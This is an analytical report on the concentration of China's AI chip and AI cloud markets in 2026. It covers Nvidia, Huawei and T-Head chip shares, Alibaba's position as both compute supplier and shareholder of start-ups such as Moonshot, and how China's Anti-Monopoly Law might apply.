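The chip figures come from a report by the market research firm IDC that Reuters saw in October. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China between January and June, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Nvidia's 34% share implies a total market of about 2 million chips.

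Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000.

| Chipmaker | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 1,156 |
| Huawei | 28% | 784 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 49 |
| Cambricon | 5% | 25 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | 16 |
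| Hygon | 3% | 9 |
| All others | 19% | 0 to 123 |
| Total | 100% | 2,039 to 2,162 |

The lower total assumes that many tiny makers share the remaining 19%. The higher one assumes two makers with 7% each and one with 5%, since T-Head ranks third and no lower-ranked maker can have a larger share. Because the shares are squared, the leaders account for most of either total. Nvidia's share is about five times T-Head's but adds almost 24 times as many points.

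Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800, so China's chip market qualifies on either assumption. US agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If Huawei bought T-Head, for example, the index would rise by 2 × 28 × 7 = 392 points. The guidelines have no legal force in China.

The market was much more concentrated in 2025. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites IDC's count of about 4 million chips that year, of which Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000 and T-Head 265,000. Those figures give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,500. Much of the drop to around 2,100 in 2026 came from US rules that limited Nvidia's supplies. Developers whose software runs only on Nvidia chips therefore had fewer chips to choose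 from, even though the market was less concentrated.

IDC counts chips, not computing power, so an H20 counts the same as an H200, which is almost seven times as fast. 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether it includes the B200 and B300. Since hardly any licensed H200s had arrived by then, the 678,000 chips were presumably H20s, slower models that need no licence, or chips that arrived without one. These chips differ greatly in how useful they are for training a large model.

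Other forecasters expected Nvidia's share to fall much further. MarketScale reports that the research firm Bernstein forecast a share of 8% in 2026. *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026) reports a TrendForce forecast of 10% for Nvidia and its American rival AMD together. Both forecasts are hard to reconcile with IDC's count. For Nvidia's 678,000 chips to make up 8% of the year's market, Nvidia would have to ship nothing after June, and Chinese customers would have to receive about 8.5 million chips in 2026, more than four times what they received in the first half. The forecasters may have measured sales in money, left out unofficial imports, or been wrong.

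Nvidia's position is stronger in training than in the market as a whole. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese chips had more than half the market in July, but that Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models. Moonshot's efforts to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips also suggest that Nvidia leads in training. An index for chips that can train a model like K3 would probably be well above 2,100, though nobody has published the shares needed to calculate it.

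### T-Head's chips and its planned listing

Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018 by combining a chip designer it had bought with one of its own research groups. T-Head applied confidentially on 11 September 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong, and Alibaba announced the plan on 10 November. AIX财经's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects to keep T-Head as a subsidiary. In March, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said T-Head's annualised revenue was around 10 billion yuan.

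T-Head's shipment rate is uncertain. Alibaba said that T-Head had delivered 470,000 AI chips by the end of February and 560,000 by the end of April, which implies 45,000 a month. IDC's 7% share comes to about 140,000 chips in six months, or 23,000 a month. Alibaba may have counted different things in its two announcements, or customers may have received an unusually large batch that spring.

Outside customers were using more than 60% of the T-Head chips in Alibaba Cloud's commercial service in March, according to Wu. Alibaba has not disclosed how much of T-Head's revenue comes from Alibaba itself.

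On its August earnings call, Alibaba said that it serves both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to cloud customers from machines built on T-Head's Zhenwu M890, each of which links 128 chips. This is evidence that T-Head's chips can run a model of K3's size in commercial use, and every request they handle frees Nvidia capacity for other work. It doesn't show that Moonshot trains on T-Head chips, though Alibaba uses them to train Qwen.

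If Moonshot did train on T-Head's chips, it would find it harder to leave Alibaba, because the chips reach customers mainly through Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic accepted a similar tie to Amazon when it adapted its software to Amazon's Trainium chips. T-Head made its software tools open source in July 2026, which helps developers write software for its chips but does not give them another place to rent the chips.

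Some customers may prefer not to depend on a competitor for chips. AIX财经 expects this to help independent makers such as Cambricon and Hygon, because Alibaba and Baidu compete with many potential buyers of their own chips. Alibaba's stated reasons for listing T-Head include getting customers, suppliers and partners to see it as a more independent business and bringing in investors who specialise in chips. Baidu is also seeking a listing for its chip unit, Kunlunxin, which applied confidentially in Hong Kong in January.

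If Alibaba sold a minority of T-Head's shares, it could still decide which customers get the chips. But Hong Kong's rules on connected transactions would cover T-Head's sales to Alibaba Cloud, so T-Head's prospectus should show how many chips Alibaba buys and perhaps at what price. T-Head would also have outside shareholders who want it to sell to whoever pays most, including Alibaba's competitors.

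Alibaba has also invested in other parts of the supply chain. It owns nearly 5% of the memory chip maker CXMT, more than CXMT's chairman holds, according to 上海证券报's *阿里合计持股长鑫科技近5%，超过董事长朱一明*. CXMT names Alibaba Cloud as one of its core customers. The stake may help Alibaba get memory when it is scarce, but it does not give Alibaba control over whom CXMT supplies.

### Why surveys of the clouds disagree

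Frost & Sullivan, a research firm, estimates that Alibaba had 42% of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2026. ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, was second, followed by Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime. The market was worth 58.1 billion yuan, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Alibaba's share comes to about 24.4 billion yuan, and the company reported roughly 21.4 billion yuan of AI product revenue for those six months. The estimate is therefore plausible, though Frost & Sullivan may define AI services a little more broadly.

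IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) gives the same firm's figures for 2025: 40.1% for Alibaba, 16.6% for Baidu, 13.4% for Volcano Engine and 7.1% for SenseTime. The Herfindahl index was therefore between about 2,110 and 2,270, almost the same as for chips in 2026. But two companies of similar size lead the chip market, while Alibaba leads the cloud market alone. Its 42% share in the first half of 2026 contributed 1,764 points to that period's index. Behind Alibaba, Volcano Engine overtook Baidu and Tencent overtook SenseTime within months.

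Other surveys put different companies first:

| Research firm and period | What it measures | Leader | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost & Sullivan, first half of 2026 | Revenue from AI infrastructure, platforms and models | Alibaba, 42% | Volcano Engine second, Baidu third |
| Frost & Sullivan, first half of 2026 | "Neoclouds" only | SenseTime, nearly 50% | |
| Omdia, 2025 | Rental of AI chips, storage and networking | Alibaba, 38.6% | |
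| IDC, first half of 2026 | Language models sold as a service | Alibaba, 46.6% | Zhipu 10.6%, Volcano Engine 10.2% |
| IDC, 2025 | Amount of large-model use on public clouds | Volcano Engine, 49.5% | Alibaba, 27% |

SenseTime is fifth in one Frost & Sullivan ranking and first in another because the second covers a narrower group of companies. Frost & Sullivan divides AI cloud companies into two types and ranks SenseTime among the neoclouds, a group that does not include Alibaba (付, 2026, *报告：AI竞争将不局限于单一GPU，全产业链生态整合成为核心*).

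The gap between Alibaba's and Volcano Engine's market shares mostly reflects whether share is measured by revenue or by use. 象先志's *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (2026) reports that Alibaba advertises its share of revenue and Volcano Engine its share of calls to models. 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* gives the revenue shares for models sold as a service. Comparing these with the shares of use suggests that Alibaba earned about eight times as much per unit of use as Volcano Engine. The true ratio may be quite different, because the two surveys cover different periods and probably define the market differently. Still, a company that sells model access cheaply will look much bigger by use than by revenue.

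The most relevant market for a developer like Moonshot is the rental of chips, storage and networking. The Omdia figure for this market comes from a release by 阿里云 (2026), Alibaba's cloud division, which had an interest in publicising a survey that ranked it first. Even this figure doesn't show who has very large clusters, because it combines customers as different as a carmaker that rents 50 chips and a developer that rents 20,000. A company could have a third of the rental market without a cluster of the size Moonshot is looking for, while a company with a small share could have one.

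### What money can buy

Alibaba's capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), and 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. The two quarters total about $17.6 billion, nearly as much as Alibaba spent in the entire previous financial year. The company attributes the September figure to more computing capacity, higher component prices and additional general-purpose processors for AI agents, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Not all of that quarter's spending therefore went toward additional AI chips.

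Alibaba's largest Chinese competitors also spend heavily. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, about half of it on AI processors. Tencent's capital spending fell by 24% to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, and its managers said it could not get enough AI chips. Baidu has spent far less than Alibaba or ByteDance. Huawei does not report its cloud investment separately from the rest of the group's. Because it makes its own chips, a comparable figure would understate how much computing power it can install.

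The 20,000 Hopper chips that Bloomberg reported would cost about $500 million, or five days of Alibaba's recent capital spending. Alibaba could easily afford another such cluster if it could get the chips, and Tencent's experience suggests that Alibaba's competitors also have trouble getting them.

Wu told investors in November that changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and investment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu expects cloud revenue growth to slow to between 30% and 45% next year, from 53% in the September quarter, partly because of the new export rules. Spending should peak in 2027 and early 2028. Wu expects T-Head's growing supply to help make Alibaba's cash flow positive again in the second half of 2028.

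### How much of China's stock 20,000 chips represent

IDC's two counts add up to about 6 million AI chips shipped in China between January 2025 and June 2026. Twenty thousand chips is about one in 300 of those, and a smaller share of all the chips installed in China, which include chips from earlier years.

The Moonshot cluster could make up a larger share of China's total by speed than by number of chips. Nvidia shipped about 2.9 million of the 6 million chips. If all of these were as slow as an H20, they would equal about 430,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Moonshot's 20,000 chips would amount to 4.6% of that if they are H100s, H800s or H200s, but only 0.7% if they are H20s. The 4.6% figure is surely too high as a share of the national total, because it omits all Chinese chips and older Nvidia chips and counts any faster chips among the 2.9 million as H20s.

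Even the largest cluster anyone has attributed to Moonshot is a small part of China's computing supply, so Alibaba could not cause a national shortage by withdrawing it. But most of the other chips are no use to Moonshot for training, because they are scattered among thousands of customers and data centres, and many are too slow or need different software. No survey counts the companies that could offer Moonshot another large training cluster.

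### Which developers rent from a shareholder

Alibaba owns shares in three of the five start-ups below. In at least two cases it is also the main known supplier of computing.

| Developer | Main known source of computing | Is the supplier a shareholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Alibaba Cloud, with other suppliers reported | Yes, with a fifth to a quarter in July 2026 by calculation |
| MiniMax | Alibaba Cloud, its largest cloud supplier in 2025 | Yes |
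| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Unclear, though it has relied on computing abroad | Alibaba owns shares and sells access to Zhipu's models |
| DeepSeek | Its own machines, at least until 2025 | Not applicable; the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for them |
| StepFun | Unclear | Tencent, which runs a rival cloud, owns shares |

Yicai reports that Alibaba Cloud is MiniMax's largest cloud supplier and that Alibaba invested a total of 2.9 billion yuan in MiniMax in 2024 and 2026. MiniMax, which listed in January 2026, can also raise money from the public if it wants to rent computing power elsewhere. Its computing bill for the first nine months of 2025 was $58 million, enough to rent about 4,500 chips around the clock at $2 per chip per hour. That is a far smaller operation than Moonshot's in 2026.

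Zhipu's position differs because it sells a lot of model access itself. IDC puts its share of the market for language models as a service at 10.6%, slightly above Volcano Engine's. A start-up can therefore compete with cloud providers for customers while renting chips from one of them.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a developer can do without rented computing power. High-Flyer, whose founder also started DeepSeek, bought thousands of Nvidia chips before export controls tightened. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. But K3 needs far more computation than V3 did, and its main training run would take about ten months on such a cluster. Export controls also prevent newer start-ups from buying chips as High-Flyer did.

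Like Alibaba, Tencent has a stake in an AI start-up, StepFun. ByteDance develops the Doubao models and serves them through its own cloud, Volcano Engine. For an independent start-up, each of the large cloud providers probably has its own models, a stake in a competing start-up, or both.

### Taking turns with scarce chips

There is a good technical argument for letting a few cloud providers hold most of the fast chips. Suppose 20 developers each want to train a model like K3, and China has 20,000 suitable chips for them. If each developer gets 1,000 chips, every run takes about 620 days. If they instead take turns using all the chips as one cluster, the first finishes after about 31 days and the last after about 620. The average wait falls to about 326 days, and nobody finishes later than under the equal split.

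This works only if one owner has all the chips on a single network, and if developers can wait while each keeps enough chips for experiments and for serving its users. A cloud company can also supply the chips they keep by moving chips between customers as demand changes.

An early place in the queue then becomes very valuable, because the developer that goes first can sell its model for more than a year and a half before the last one is ready. Alibaba would choose the order in its own clusters, where Qwen's researchers, Moonshot and MiniMax could all be waiting. It might decide by price, contract date or how much each result is worth to Alibaba, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

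象先志 relays IDC's finding that rents for AI chips that comply with the rules have risen, after falling steeply in 2024. A 10% rise would add about $40 million a year to Moonshot's reported Alibaba bill. Alibaba also reports, in 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报* (2026), that larger prepayments for cloud services partly offset its cash outflow in the September quarter. That may just reflect a growing business, but it is also consistent with customers paying early to secure scarce capacity. If they are, start-ups with less cash would have to wait longer for it.

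Alibaba's recent results give it a financial reason to supply computing power to paying customers such as Moonshot. Its AI cloud and chip business made an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 饶. The division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, partly because the Qwen app cost more to run. In the short term, Alibaba probably earns a profit on a chip it rents to Moonshot, while using the same chip to answer free users' questions adds to Qwen's losses. But Alibaba has shown that it will bear large losses to build up Qwen, so paying customers will not necessarily get priority.

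Cloud providers compete for customers who need ordinary amounts of computing. Volcano Engine rose from outside the top five suppliers of cloud infrastructure to carmakers in early 2024 to second place in 2026, according to 象先志. When the carmaker Voyah put a cloud contract out to tender in March, Alibaba came first with a bid of about 11.9 million yuan, ahead of Tencent and Huawei, and Volcano Engine also bid. Having four bidders gives a buyer like Voyah some power over the price. Moonshot's reported computing bill is more than a hundred times as large as Alibaba's bid, and far fewer companies could compete for a contract of that size.

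State computing hubs add to the choice of suppliers. Local governments and state-owned carriers have built large data centres, and several cities subsidise start-ups with vouchers for computing. Many of these centres use Chinese chips, so they are mostly useful for inference and smaller training runs. Some also depend on Alibaba. At the Qinghai centre, for example, China Unicom uses T-Head chips through Alibaba's cloud. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, links the chipmakers' growth to Beijing's push for self-reliance, which gives the state considerable influence over the chips in these hubs.

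Open weights also limit the clouds' power, because anyone with suitable machines can run K3. Alibaba could not remove Kimi from the market by refusing to host it. A small company can also adapt K3 for far less than it would cost to train a new model. But the published weights are not enough to train K4, and a developer that loses its training cluster may have no new models to release.

The argument about choice is therefore strong for companies that use AI models but weak for the few that train the largest ones. Washington and Beijing probably have more influence than any cloud provider over the total supply of computing power for those few, because a change in either government's permits could double or halve it. Cloud providers decide how to divide the supply that the two governments allow.

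### What Chinese competition law covers

China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids companies with a dominant position from abusing it, for example by charging unfair prices, insisting on exclusivity or refusing to supply a customer without good reason. The law presumes that a company is dominant if it has at least half of a market. Two companies that together have at least two thirds, or three that have at least three quarters, are also presumed dominant, except any with less than a tenth. Companies can rebut the presumption, and the regulator can find a supplier dominant below these levels if other firms depend heavily on it.

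Nvidia and Huawei together have 62% of chip shipments, just short of the two thirds at which the law presumes that two companies are jointly dominant. Alibaba has 42% of AI cloud revenue and 46.6% of the market for language models as a service, both below the half at which the law presumes that a single company is dominant. But Volcano Engine and Alibaba together had 76.5% of model use in 2025, enough to be presumed jointly dominant. The choice of survey could therefore decide a case before anyone looked at how the companies behaved. A regulator might also define a much narrower market for clusters of more than 10,000 fast chips, in which Alibaba could have a larger share.

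The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the law, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for stopping merchants on its shopping sites from also selling on competing ones. Requiring start-ups to rent computing power only from Alibaba Cloud would raise a similar legal question, but Alibaba is not known to do this. Quartr lists a regulatory fine among the reasons for Alibaba's lower profit in the June quarter of 2026 but does not say what the fine was for.

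The regulator's best-known case about AI hardware concerns Nvidia. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the regulator required it to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. In November, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. The case followed several rounds of American export controls and was at least as much about trade as about access to computing clusters.

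No Chinese authority is known to have studied partnerships between AI companies and the cloud providers that invest in them, as the FTC did, or to have ruled on Alibaba's stake in Moonshot. Merger law probably did not require Alibaba to report its original purchase to regulators. A buyer must do so only if it gains control or decisive influence and at least two of the companies involved are large enough. Since January 2024, that has meant each having more than 800 million yuan in annual revenue in China. Moonshot's chatbot was a few months old when Alibaba invested, so the company's revenue was almost certainly far below the threshold.

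Moonshot may now be large enough that Alibaba would need approval from China's merger regulator before turning its minority stake into control. Sacra estimates Moonshot's annualised revenue for August 2026 at $1 billion, or about 6.7 billion yuan, and Moonshot would meet the revenue test for merger review if an eighth of that came from China over a full year. The regulator could then attach conditions about who else gets Alibaba's chips, much as it did when Nvidia bought Mellanox. It has no such opportunity while Alibaba keeps its current stake and only decides how much computing to rent out.
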